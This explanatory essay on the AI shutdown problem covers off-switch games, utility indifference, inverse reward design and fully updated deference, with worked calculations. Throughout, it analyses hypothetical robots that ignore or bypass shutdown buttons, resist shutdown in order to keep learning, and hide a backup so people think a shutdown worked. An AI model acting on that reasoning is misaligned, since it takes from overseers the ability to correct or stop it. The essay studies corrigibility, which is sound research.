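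According to the faulty function, ordering instant coffee is a mistake whether θ is 0 or 1, and the mistake is equally unlikely in both cases. The robot therefore treats her order as a slip and still considers both values of θ equally likely, even if she repeats the order a hundred times.

For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any policy with a positive expected reward, and in this game she has none. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Her reward in each of these is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, and the average cannot exceed −0.6. Her best possible average is lower still, at 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05.

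The total is negative only because of the numbers Carey chose. If fewer than one robot in 17 were faulty, the owner would gain on average. But a faulty robot would do just as much damage when θ is 1, and she still could not persuade it not to grind.

### Adding a shutdown button

In the next game, she has a shutdown button. Once the robot has started preparing the grinder, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0, but the robot decides whether to comply. The faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so it treats this order as a slip too and ignores it. Her best average is still −1.05.

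Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human orders it to, and otherwise lets it use its own judgement. The human can now order instant coffee first, then order a shutdown if the robot starts using the grinder anyway. A working robot makes the instant coffee, worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, worth 0, so this policy averages 0.9.

Carey has to show only one policy with a positive value, and the human has a better one than this. If she doesn't mind the noise, she can order grinding and let either kind of robot go ahead. If she hates it, she can give the two orders above. With this better policy, a working robot averages 1.5 and a faulty one 1, for an overall average of 1.45. The override raises her best average by 2.5, exactly the loss it prevents.

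The override stops working if the robot can avoid the button. In the fourth game, the robot can reach the grinder by another route that avoids the button state, without losing any reward. The faulty robot slightly prefers this route because it thinks its owner might order a shutdown by mistake. If she makes a mistake once in a hundred times and then picks one of four orders at random, the chance of an accidental shutdown is 1 in 400. Since the robot values grinding at 28 on average, it expects to lose 0.07 by going past the button. It therefore takes the other route, and the best average result she can get falls back to −1.05.

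A robot with the correct reward function has the opposite incentive. After an order to grind, it is almost certain that θ is 0, but there is a small chance that it is wrong and would cause a loss of 50. Going past the button gives the human a second chance to stop it. With the same error rate, this route is worth at least 0.16 more to the robot than the other one. The value of information therefore leads only the robot that needs to be stopped to avoid its off switch.

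### Paying the robot to stop

A designer might instead try to make shutdown attractive. In the fifth game, the robot gets a reward of 100 for shutting down, although shutdown is still worth 0 to the human. The faulty robot expects only 54 from grinding, so it goes to the button state and switches itself off. The working robot does the same. This prevents harm, but the human gets no coffee, so the game is worth exactly 0.

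A smaller reward for shutting down would not make only the faulty robot shut down. If the reward is below 2, the faulty robot always prefers grinding, which it thinks is worth at least 2. If the reward is above 2, the working robot always prefers shutdown, because it can never get more than 2 by working. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends machines that want to be switched off, partly because a machine that escaped human control would then shut down instead of harming anyone. In Carey's game, such a machine would never do any work, because the switch is always within reach.

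Utility indifference is a more careful way to compensate an AI for shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with its own goals would then have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Instead, Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation. One requirement on Arbital's *Utility indifference* page is that the AI wants to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

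In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) claim that such methods work even when nobody fully understands what the agent's reward implies. This would be useful here because the programmers do not know about the sign error. The robot calculates the right compensation from whatever reward function it has, so the programmers would not have to.

Carey tests what he calls a very naive version of the idea, in which a robot in the button state gets the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The faulty robot expects 28 either way, so it has no reason to resist shutdown there. But it decides whether to enter the button state before the compensation applies. In the conference version of Carey's paper, avoiding the button lowers the robot's reward by 0.01 in one game and raises it by 0.01 in the other.

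If avoiding the button lowers the faulty robot's payoff by 0.01, the robot goes past the button and the owner can stop it. The policy worth 0.9 works again, and she can get up to 1.45 if an indifferent robot carries on until she tells it to stop. If avoiding the button raises the robot's payoff by 0.01, the robot avoids it, and her best average is −1.05. This difference of 0.02 determines whether she can prevent a loss of 50. Carey considers a gain from avoiding the button just as realistic as a penalty, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

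Carey matches the failures to the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent:

| Game | Owner's best average | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Robot may ignore the button | −1.05 | It has an incentive to shut down when told to |
| Robot can avoid the button at no cost | −1.05 | It has no incentive to prevent a press, and builds only sub-agents that obey |
| Shutdown earns 100 | 0 | It has no incentive to press its own button |
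| Indifference, avoiding the button earns 0.01 | −1.05 | It has no incentive to prevent a press, and builds only sub-agents that obey |

None of the games contains a sub-agent. Carey argues that bypassing the button is equivalent to removing the parts that carry out a shutdown, or to becoming an agent without a button. A robot that gains by bypassing the button would gain in the same way by building a successor that cannot be shut down.

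*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds the same gap in a different version of indifference, where the compensation does not cancel a separate incentive to press or disable the button. It recommends designing the agent and the button so that tampering takes substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather spend on its work. In Carey's terms, this turns the gain of 0.01 into a loss. To be sure of that result, the designer would have to anticipate every way the agent could get around the button and everything it might gain by doing so.

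Carey also considers compensating the robot for everything it could earn by avoiding shutdown, including the extra 0.01. The robot would be exactly indifferent, and the theory would often not determine what it does. The designer could add a rule that the robot defers to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so the rule would give it little autonomy, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

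Carey and Everitt later proved that, under certain assumptions, indifference makes an agent obey the shutdown orders people actually give. One assumption is that the agent will still be able to obey a shutdown order after pursuing its ordinary goal as if no such order could come. A robot that benefits from avoiding its shutdown button does not meet this assumption.

### The premise that fails

Carey's games do not contradict the earlier theorems. The guarantee that Milli and colleagues proved requires the robot to have the correct posterior over θ. The faulty robot cannot learn that posterior because it interprets every order using the wrong function.

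Under Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game", a robot has a positive incentive to wait only if it thinks the action might be harmful. The theorem applies here if we leave out the instant coffee and assume that the owner always decides correctly. For a robot with the right function, grinding without asking is worth −24, switching itself off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1, so the incentive to wait, Δ, is 1. The faulty robot reasons correctly from false beliefs that grinding without asking and waiting are both worth 28, so its Δ is 0. If it thinks the owner might make a mistake, Δ is negative.

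Later writers treat this as a condition on the original result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey for the point that an agent may still be incorrigible if its uncertainty about the reward function is not "appropriately specified". Clark (2026) says in *The Veto Variable* that agents uncertain of their objectives prefer to defer if they are well calibrated and the human is sufficiently rational.

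Carey says that an error in the prior could cause the same failure. In the first game, the error would have to be extreme. Suppose the robot has the right reward function but thinks θ is very unlikely to be 1. If it believes that its owner slips once in a hundred times, an order for instant coffee multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The robot then makes instant coffee unless its prior for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 10,000. Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior, but the robot with the wrong reward function has no hypothesis under which grinding would be harmful.

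In other games, a much smaller error in the prior is enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants either shape A, which requires the next block to go at the side, or shape B, which allows it to go at the side or on top. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it expects someone who wants B to choose the side half the time. When she puts a block at the side, the odds that she wants A only double.

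If the robot's prior probability for A is b, its posterior is at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it thinks she is. With b = 0.3, the posterior is at most 0.46, so the robot still thinks B is more likely and completes B by adding a block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have completed B by adding one at the side. Whenever the prior for A is below one third, she has no move that gets her shape A.

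Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat her moves as deliberate signals. If she wants B and knows the robot is watching, she does slightly better to put the block on top, because this is less ambiguous. A robot that expects her to do this can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. They prove that in a certain class of games, a single move then identifies the goal whatever the robot's prior, provided the true goal is among the robot's candidates. In Carey's first game, the faulty function makes grinding the best choice for every candidate θ, so the robot still cannot interpret an order for instant coffee as a signal of what she wants.

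### Is this only a software fault?

One could object that Carey has shown only that broken software misbehaves. Any design can fail if a programmer gets a sign wrong, and "The Off-Switch Game" does not claim to protect against that. Carey's answer is that a shutdown button has to work even when the reward function or the prior contains errors, because people want the button for stopping the system when every other assurance has failed, for instance when the system is ignoring its operators.

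A robot that relies on value uncertainty uses the same reward function to decide what to do and whether to obey a shutdown command, so one wrong sign in that function makes the robot harmful and also removes its incentive to shut down. A car would have the same weakness if its emergency brake worked only when the engine software had no faults.

Carey also thinks such errors are likely in practice. Reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions would take far too much computation, so programmers will use many approximations. These would all have to be free of bugs and allow the agent to learn whatever turns out to matter in future. MIRI concluded in its announcement of the paper that a system needs further lines of defence even if it learns its utility function.

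*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care what people want. It points out that a request to shut down changes such an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it carries on, so the agent is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and evading the request. Expecting resistance requires assuming that the agent is largely unconcerned with human preferences or badly confused about them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's faulty robot cares only about its owner's preferences, but a single sign error is enough to confuse it this badly.

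The games make the case look stronger partly because Carey lets the human follow any policy, so the human never has to make a mistake. A robot that blindly followed all the human's orders would average 1.5 whether or not its reward function was faulty, which is better than the average in any of the games with a button. If the human did make mistakes, the designer would have to weigh the harm from faulty robots against the harm from obeying bad orders, and Carey's numbers do not measure this trade-off.

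Each game is also played only once. If the games were repeated, the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues would probably catch this error. The faulty robot expects every owner to order grinding, so it would fail the test if an owner who hates noise kept ordering instant coffee, and it would then obey her permanently.

A hard-coded override could have bugs too. Carey grants that any shutdown button depends on some part of the system working, and wants that part to be small enough for programmers to verify.

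### Making the robot doubt its reward function

Supporters of value uncertainty can reply more directly that the faulty robot was uncertain about θ but certain about the sign, so the designer should make it uncertain about the sign too.

This works in Carey's first game. Suppose the robot knows that one reward function in ten has a sign error. With the faulty function, it initially sees a 5% chance that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which is the only case where an order for instant coffee would make sense. If the robot believes that its owner makes a mistake one time in a hundred, the order raises this probability to about 91%. The expected value of grinding then falls from 22.8 to about −43, so the robot makes instant coffee.

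The robot obeys if it thinks there is more than about a 0.5% chance that the sign is wrong, so a doubt much smaller than 10% is enough. A working robot with the same 10% doubt still obeys her. Her best average result rises from −1.05 to 1.5, even without a shutdown button.

The designer in this example had to think of the exact mistake in advance. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer a more general method. Their robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind. The function therefore provides little evidence about what she would want in situations she never considered.

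In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward function does not penalise it. A robot that followed the function literally would drive through lava whenever that was the shortest route. Rob instead reasons that Alice tested the function on maps without lava, where a function that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour. He therefore cannot infer from her choice whether she minds lava.

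The model has a simple form. Let w* be the weights of the true reward function and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote down. The probability that she writes w̃ when she means w* is proportional to

exp(β × the average true reward of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment).

The training environment is the one the designer had in mind, such as Alice's maps without lava. A larger β here means a more reliable designer, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. Rob combines this model of the designer with a prior over w* and uses Bayes' rule to infer what Alice probably meant.

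Rob can't benefit from this uncertainty just by maximising expected reward. Suppose driving through lava saves time worth 10, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the lava does damage worth 50. The shortcut is worth 5 on average, so he would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make him choose the plan with the best worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. The shortcut's worst case is −40, so he goes round the lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to handling mistaken objectives. An off switch is useful for the same reason, because the designer's answer is valuable to a robot that is in doubt.

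In simulated tests of the method, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava made up 5% of the test maps. In the hardest tests, Rob had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. He still entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward function literally. The problem was much harder for both robots when Alice's function relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

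The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed in the test. The written reward relied on one sensor, but one that relied on the other sensor would have done equally well in training. Rob went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Whether this would correct Carey's sign error depends on what the designer tested. If she never tried the robot with an owner who hates noise, both signs would have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot would remain uncertain about the sign and follow its owner's orders.

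If the designer did test with such an owner, a function with the wrong sign would have produced −50 instead of 1. With β = 1, if she meant 2 − 52θ, she would be e⁵¹, or about 10²², times less likely to write the wrong sign than the right one. The robot would therefore be almost certain that she meant the sign it was given, and a single order for instant coffee would not change that. Inverse reward design covers situations that the designer did not foresee, but a typing error made after the tests would mislead this robot as badly as Carey's robot.

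### If the wider model is also wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method works well only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Their reward functions are sums of weighted features, so if they had described the terrain by its colour values, probably no function in the model would have represented the true reward well. They also use a simple model of the designer's mistakes and leave systematic errors to future work. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must know the written reward, the set of functions the designer chose from and the planning method that turns a reward into behaviour. An error in any of these could distort the robot's uncertainty about the true reward.

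When Rob plans for the worst case, he avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. His choice can also depend on what he compares each plan with. For example, if the designer gives one action a value of exactly 0 under every candidate function, Rob will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. In early tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing plans with typical behaviour in training, but they expect the best comparison to depend on the situation.

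The AI's model of the person can also be wrong. Carey and Everitt construct two games in which an AI asks an operator which of three actions she wants. The AI can distort her answer and then correct for the distortion, but the right correction differs between the games. A CIRL agent chooses its correction based on which game it considers more likely. If it picks the wrong game, it misreads the answer it distorted.

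In other cases, the model lacks the concept a correction refers to. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes agents that modify themselves and discard concepts such as consent or harm because they seem unnecessary for earning reward. These agents would then treat human corrections about those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. Carey's faulty robot treats an order for instant coffee the same way. Adding doubt about the sign fixed that case only because the designer knew which hypothesis was missing.

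Benavoli and colleagues leave open how much their results depend on the prior. They assume that the human and the robot both know the prior, which they consider unlikely in real applications. They also ask whether designers could use knowledge of human utility to build priors that favour deferring to people.

Widening the model is still worthwhile if it covers most of the likely errors. If one reward function in ten is faulty and the wider model handles nine in ten of these faults, the owner's best average in Carey's first game rises from −1.05 to 1.245. An override that the robot could not avoid would raise it to 1.495. Most of the improvement comes from the wider model, but in the remaining 1% of cases the robot still has no reason of its own to stop.

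## Why an agent may prefer learning from humans to being shut down by them

Carey's faulty robot ignored its owner because its programmers had made a mistake. Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" arises without any such mistake. He argues that an agent that is unsure of its goal, knows that people can help it find out, and reasons correctly would rather study people than let them switch it off.

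The goal here is the agent's ideal target, the utility function that its own rules define as correct. A fully updated agent has taken in all the evidence it can get about that target.

### The case for deference

Designers would like an AI to see itself as they see it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that reasons as if it were incomplete, its design might contain errors that outsiders want to correct, and doing anything large or new without asking first would be dangerous. Unlike an agent with one fixed utility function, an agent with value uncertainty can represent the possibility that somebody guessed the function wrongly. Yudkowsky therefore accepts such uncertainty as a necessary step and asks whether it is enough.

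In his set-up on Arbital, an AI assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI also believes that people tend to pursue whichever function is true, and that they would therefore achieve fairly good results by that function on their own. They may be less capable than the AI, and their goal may differ slightly from the true function.

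As an example, take a household robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants coffee, tea or cocoa. The right drink is worth 1 to her if the robot makes it, and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot is off, she makes her own drink, which is worth 0.6 on average. The robot starts to make coffee, and she reaches for the off switch. Because she tends to act on what she wants, the robot concludes that she does not want coffee and now considers tea and cocoa equally likely. Yudkowsky gives the AI five options at this point:

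| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with coffee | 0 |
| Switch to tea | 0.5 |
| Switch to cocoa | 0.5 |
| Do whatever is best on average for the two remaining candidates | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let her make her own drink | 0.6 |

Shutdown has the highest value, although she is worse at making drinks than the robot. In general, the AI prefers shutdown to its best compromise if

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

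Here c is the outcome of the compromise, v₂ is what people would bring about if U₂ were true, and v₃ is what they would bring about if U₃ were true. The AI has to choose c without knowing which function is true. What people do depends on the true function, and this can make up for their being much less skilled than the AI.

Shutdown's advantage over acting on a guess grows with the number of possible goals. Astral Codex Ten points out that people might want any of a million things. If these were equally likely and had nothing in common, a guess would on average be worth a millionth as much as knowing the right one, and shutdown would be better if people could achieve more than that on their own.

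An AI won't defer to people if a good compromise exists. If the owner would value hot milk at 0.7 whether she wanted tea or cocoa, the robot would make hot milk and stay on. An AI also won't defer if what people would do scores badly on every goal it considers possible. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is sure the true goal is either paperclips or staples. On the average of those two utility functions, a universe filled half with each probably scores higher than anything people would plausibly do.

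### The sixth option

None of the five options lets the robot learn more before it acts. Yudkowsky adds a sixth, in which the robot avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about the true function, and then optimises what the evidence supports. For example, the robot could block the switch, watch which tin its owner takes from the cupboard, and make that drink.

If the robot ends up with the right drink with probability q, this plan is worth q before subtracting any value lost through learning and resistance. By that measure, it is better than guessing if q is above 0.5 and better than shutdown if q is above 0.6. With perfect learning, it is worth 1, the most any plan could achieve. Astral Codex Ten calls the sixth option clearly better than the others, but this is true only if learning is accurate enough and neither learning nor resistance loses too much value.

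A longer list of candidates for what humans value makes shutdown look much better than guessing, but it does little to make shutdown look better than learning from humans, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to tell a million candidates apart.

The robot can learn to exceed 60% accuracy from the same knowledge that makes the owner useful after shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6 because she is half asleep and takes the right tin three times out of four, and the right drink is worth 0.8 when she makes it. A robot that copies her choice of tin gets 0.75. In general, if she chooses correctly with probability r and her drinks are worth a fraction s of the robot's, shutdown is worth r × s and copying her is worth r. The robot does better by copying whenever it is more skilled than she is and can see her choice before it acts.

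The robot may stop learning before it is certain. Suppose it can watch her choose several times, her choices are independent, each has a 75% chance of being right, and the delay from each observation lowers her payoff by 0.02. If the robot has to fix the number of observations in advance, five is best. It then makes the right drink 90% of the time, for a net value of about 0.80. With seven observations it would be right 93% of the time, but the net value would fall to 0.79. Yudkowsky similarly argues in an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain.

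Freedman and Gleave's robot in the 100-round game also ignored a shutdown order so that it could keep learning. But it learned by proposing actions, so it still needed the human's answers. Yudkowsky's agent eventually doesn't need anyone's answers, and Garber and colleagues proved that an AI in that position never needs to defer.

### Attempts to keep the agent from learning

One possible repair is to make the agent believe that it can't learn from observation which function is true. The sixth option would then be no better than a guess. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers three ways to do this and finds that each also removes something deference requires.

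If the designer made the agent regard human behaviour as uninformative, the agent would lose its reason to defer. It defers because it expects people to pursue the true function after shutdown, and behaviour that depends on the true function is evidence about it. Suppose the robot believes that its owner picks a tin at random. Copying her is then worth 0.5, the same as guessing, and shutdown is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the robot guesses and stays on.

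Yudkowsky's answer assumes that a running agent can observe or predict what people would do after shutdown. It does not exclude a case in which the owner can work out what she wants only when the robot is off and the kitchen is quiet. The robot could then, without inconsistency, expect 0.6 from shutdown and only 0.5 from staying on. But a capable agent probably could not stay in this position for long, since it could leave her in peace for a while and watch from a distance.

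Alternatively, the designer could make human behaviour ambiguous, so that people would do the same thing whichever candidate was true. For example, the owner might always make hot milk, which she values at 0.6 whether she would rather have tea or cocoa. The robot then can't learn which she prefers by watching her. But an action that suits every remaining candidate is a good compromise, and the robot can take it too. If hot milk made by the robot is worth 0.7 to her, the robot will make it instead of shutting down. Yudkowsky says only that the AI can "probably" do better than people here, because this depends on the AI being more skilled.

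Finally, the agent might have doubts that no possible observation could settle and that have no connection with human behaviour. In that case, it has no reason to defer in the first place. Once it has learned all it can, it acts as if it had a fixed utility function, the average of the remaining candidates weighted by their probabilities:

U_Δ = Σᵢ P(i) × Uᵢ

If the robot ends up with a probability of 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for cocoa, it values tea at 0.7 and cocoa at 0.3, and makes tea every time. An off switch makes a difference only while the robot can still learn from someone pressing it, so it makes no difference to Yudkowsky's agent, which has nothing left to learn.

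*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on LessWrong, draws a practical conclusion from this. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* recommends that anyone with a safety proposal based on value uncertainty should ask how much the agent expects to learn, and not how uncertain it is. The post measures this by the average distance between the agent's present beliefs and those it will hold after m more steps:

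Expected information gain = E[KL(beliefs at time t + m ‖ beliefs at time t)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. A robot that thinks a person is equally likely to prefer tea or cocoa expects to gain 0.19 bits of information from seeing one choice, if the person picks the preferred drink 75% of the time. A robot that is already 99% sure of the preference expects to gain only 0.008 bits from the same choice. If the first robot believes the person chooses at random, it expects to gain nothing, although it is just as uncertain about the preference.

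The post suggests that an agent that expects to learn more about its goal will act more conservatively in the meantime. This seems right for actions such as demolishing a house, but from the agent's point of view, shutdown may be just as hard to reverse, and it ends the agent's chance to learn. This caution can therefore give the agent a reason to resist shutdown as well as to avoid other drastic steps.

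Another response is to reject the averaging. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer, but that its learning need not end in precise probabilities. It may instead have imprecise credences, which give each candidate a range of probabilities, or equivalently incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. If the robot can narrow the probability of tea only to between 0.3 and 0.7, the value of making tea lies in the same range, so the robot ranks it neither above nor below shutdown, which is worth 0.6. A designer could add a rule that the robot defers in such cases. This rule would help with doubts that nothing can resolve, but the robot would still prefer the sixth option to shutdown, because a method of learning that is right 90% of the time for either drink is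 worth 0.9 at every probability in the range.

### From learning later to resisting now

The robot has not yet learned whether the owner wants tea or cocoa when she reaches for the switch. The argument therefore needs a reason why future learning changes what the robot does now. Arbital contains two claims about this, and one requires much more foresight from the robot than the other.

An AI that expects to learn later may find it better to avoid shutdown now. The robot only has to expect that it will choose the right drink often enough for the plan to be worth more than 0.6, and it can expect this without predicting which drink it will make. In the exchange with Russell on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky says that the AI can foresee the end of its learning and will defend itself in advance.

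The stronger claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be exactly as corrigible or incorrigible as one that had the fully updated utility function from the start. Yudkowsky bases this on a rule of probability: a reasoner who handles evidence properly cannot expect to change its mind in a known direction. For any hypothesis H, its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later:

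P(H) = E[P(H | evidence)]

Suppose an AI is 95% sure that it will eventually be at least 99% confident that it should act without human interference. Then it must already be at least 94% confident that it should. Yudkowsky adds that an advanced AI will be at least as good as people at making such predictions, so if people can foresee what it will conclude, it can too, and it will act accordingly. He thinks human-level reasoning would be enough for this, and possibly less.

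Although the robot cannot foresee whether it will choose tea or cocoa, it can foresee that either conclusion would lead it to stay on. It therefore already behaves toward the off switch as if it had updated its beliefs.

The stronger claim fails when some of the conclusions the robot might reach favor shutdown and others favor staying on. Suppose that after the owner reaches for the switch, the robot assigns a probability of 0.35 to her wanting tea, 0.35 to cocoa, and 0.3 to quiet. If she wants quiet, shutting down immediately is worth 1, while staying on just long enough to find this out and then switching itself off is worth 0.9. Learning is perfect and has no other drawback.

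| What she wants | Probability | Shut down now | Learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cocoa | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The robot resists, even though it thinks there is a 30% chance that it will soon switch itself off. If she does want quiet, a fully updated robot would have obeyed her at once, so the robot that is still learning is less corrigible in this case. The table also shows that the robot would shut down immediately if staying on when she wanted quiet were worth less than about 0.07, because finding out what she wanted would do too much harm.

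The modest claim therefore covers more cases and is enough to defeat the proposal, but it applies only to an agent that thinks of the sixth option. A robot that considers only the original five will shut down when its owner reaches for the switch, though it may stop doing so once it can plan further ahead.

The same reasoning applies when people want to correct the agent rather than just switch it off. Yudkowsky calls the agent's rules for identifying its ideal target its meta-utility function. If programmers try to replace these rules with others that lead to a different target, the agent has the same default reason to resist as an agent with a fixed utility function. The household robot might welcome the news that its owner wants cocoa, because under its rules this is evidence about its target, but it has no such reason to welcome a change that would make it serve her neighbour.

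### A limitation that the off-switch paper acknowledges

The conclusion of "The Off-Switch Game" describes almost the same plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if the robot had sources of information about its objective other than the off switch, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to act or switch itself off. They don't calculate when this would happen, but it is easy to work out from their payoffs.

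In the grinder example, grinding coffee early in the morning is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Suppose the robot can read her diary, which tells it correctly with probability a whether she would welcome the noise. If it disables the switch and does what the diary suggests, its expected payoff is

0.8 × a × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − a) × 20 = 12a − 4

If the owner never errs, asking her is worth 8, and the diary is worth as much only if it is always right (a = 1). If she errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 6.8, and the robot does better with the diary once it is more than 90% reliable. At 95%, the diary is worth 7.4. After reading it, the robot puts the probability that grinding is good at either 0.99 or 0.17. It would ask this owner only if that probability were between 0.182 and 0.947, so it decides without asking her.

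An infallible owner is safe from the diary because the only two outcomes are grinding and shutdown, and her answer already selects the better one. She has less protection in Yudkowsky's case. When she rejects coffee, shutdown gives her 0.6, but another action, tea or cocoa, would give her 1. His objection is therefore consistent with Theorem 1, which shows that a robot with one proposal should let a rational person reject it. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that can learn from the rejection and then find a better action.

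### When resistance would not pay

The calculations so far have counted the cost of learning but have treated resistance as free and certain to work. Suppose instead that an attempt to resist succeeds with probability s and lowers the owner's payoff by k whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the robot is off and she makes her own drink. With learning worth 0.8 after five observations, resisting is better than complying if

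s × (0.8 − 0.6) > k

A one-in-ten chance of success is enough if k is below 0.02. If k is above 0.2, the robot complies even when an attempt to disable the switch is certain to succeed. Making the switch harder to disable therefore removes the incentive only if the robot also loses something by trying. Clark draws a related distinction. Weakening people's power to override an agent has value for the agent, other things being equal, but Clark counts this value as an incentive only if the agent can do so without losing more than it gains. Otherwise, Clark calls it a "regret". Clark's argument concerns agents that regard their goals as settled, but the distinction applies equally well to an agent that expects to settle its goal later.

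The loss from overruling the owner may come from her own preferences. If being overruled by a machine would lower her payoff by 0.3, a robot that shares her payoff and knows this will comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that a well-known shutdown theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with its button. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that minds tampering as such. The paper gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks, to show how a request can change what an agent prefers.

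Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with the wrong goal would not always come into conflict with people. On Arbital he lists several exceptions:

- The best achievable outcome is the same by the AI's standards and by ours.
- The AI's goal is a limited task, and it has no use for anything beyond what the task requires.
- The AI expects its plans to satisfy people well enough that they will not oppose them.
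- The AI expects people to achieve nearly as much of its goal as it could, so a fight would cost more than it could win.

The figure of 0.6 understates the importance of the last exception, because people might not have to manage alone after a shutdown. They might repair and restart the robot, or use a better one. If the owner expects to have a repaired robot by breakfast, shutdown might be worth 0.9, and a robot that expects 0.8 from learning first would comply, provided it trusted the repaired robot to pursue the same target. But the programmers may want to change the target, in which case the prospect of a more capable successor gives the present robot an extra reason to resist.

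Learning may also depend on the owner's cooperation. If she leaves the house as soon as the robot blocks the switch, the robot can no longer see which tin she chooses. If its accuracy then falls to 0.55, the plan is worth less than shutdown. Even if she stays, she may choose whatever she thinks will calm the robot, and her choices would then be poor evidence of her taste.

This protection weakens as the agent learns. A robot that already has a record of her last five breakfasts does not need to watch a sixth. An agent that depends on people's goodwill also has a reason to hide its resistance. Yudkowsky mentions that an AI could make a hidden backup and let people switch off the original hardware, so they think the shutdown worked and try nothing further. The need for cooperation is therefore a better safeguard early on, when the agent still has much to learn and few ways to deceive anyone.

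An agent may also need people for their knowledge of facts, like the robot that did not know a guest was asleep in the next room. Clark's argument does not cover agents that expect an override to correct their own mistakes in pursuing a goal. If the owner can see errors that the robot could not find, the robot has a reason to let her keep the ability to switch it off, even after it has learned all about her tastes. If the robot could find those errors just as well by asking her or looking around the house, the sixth option becomes attractive again, this time as a way to learn facts.

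Russell also replies that continuing to observe people is an action they may want to veto. Whether the owner should regret the robot's resistance depends on whether the target it learns is what she really wants.

### A doubt that survives learning

The owner's behaviour in the example is odd, because if the robot would soon find out what she wants and serve her perfectly, she gains by leaving it on. A well-informed owner who still reaches for the switch may therefore be telling the robot that she expects it to do badly however much it learns, rather than that she doesn't want coffee.

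This is what Yudkowsky wants the AI to conclude. On Arbital he says that a shutdown attempt should lead it to infer that even its fully updated function would serve the true one worse than people would by themselves. The household robot could represent this with an extra hypothesis, "my learning goes wrong", under which anything it does after studying its owner is worth −1. If this hypothesis has probability w, and learning is otherwise worth 0.8, staying on is worth

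0.8(1 − w) − w = 0.8 − 1.8w

Shutdown is still worth 0.6, so the robot should shut down if w is above 0.11. Suppose w starts at 0.05. While nobody objects, the robot expects 0.71 from learning and keeps learning. If its owner is nine times as likely to reach for the switch when its learning is going wrong as when it is going well, w rises to 0.32 when she reaches for it. Staying on is then worth only 0.22, so the robot shuts down.

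But a capable robot would investigate this hypothesis like any other. It might ask its owner why she reached for the switch, or check how its past conclusions turned out. Suppose it can find out for certain, without losing any value, whether its learning is going wrong. If the learning is going wrong, the robot shuts down and she gets 0.6. Otherwise it carries on and she gets 0.8. With w at 0.32, staying on to investigate is worth about 0.74, so the robot resists after all. Yudkowsky asks why an agent with any explicit structure of uncertainty would not simply update on the shutdown attempt and then trust its new conclusions.

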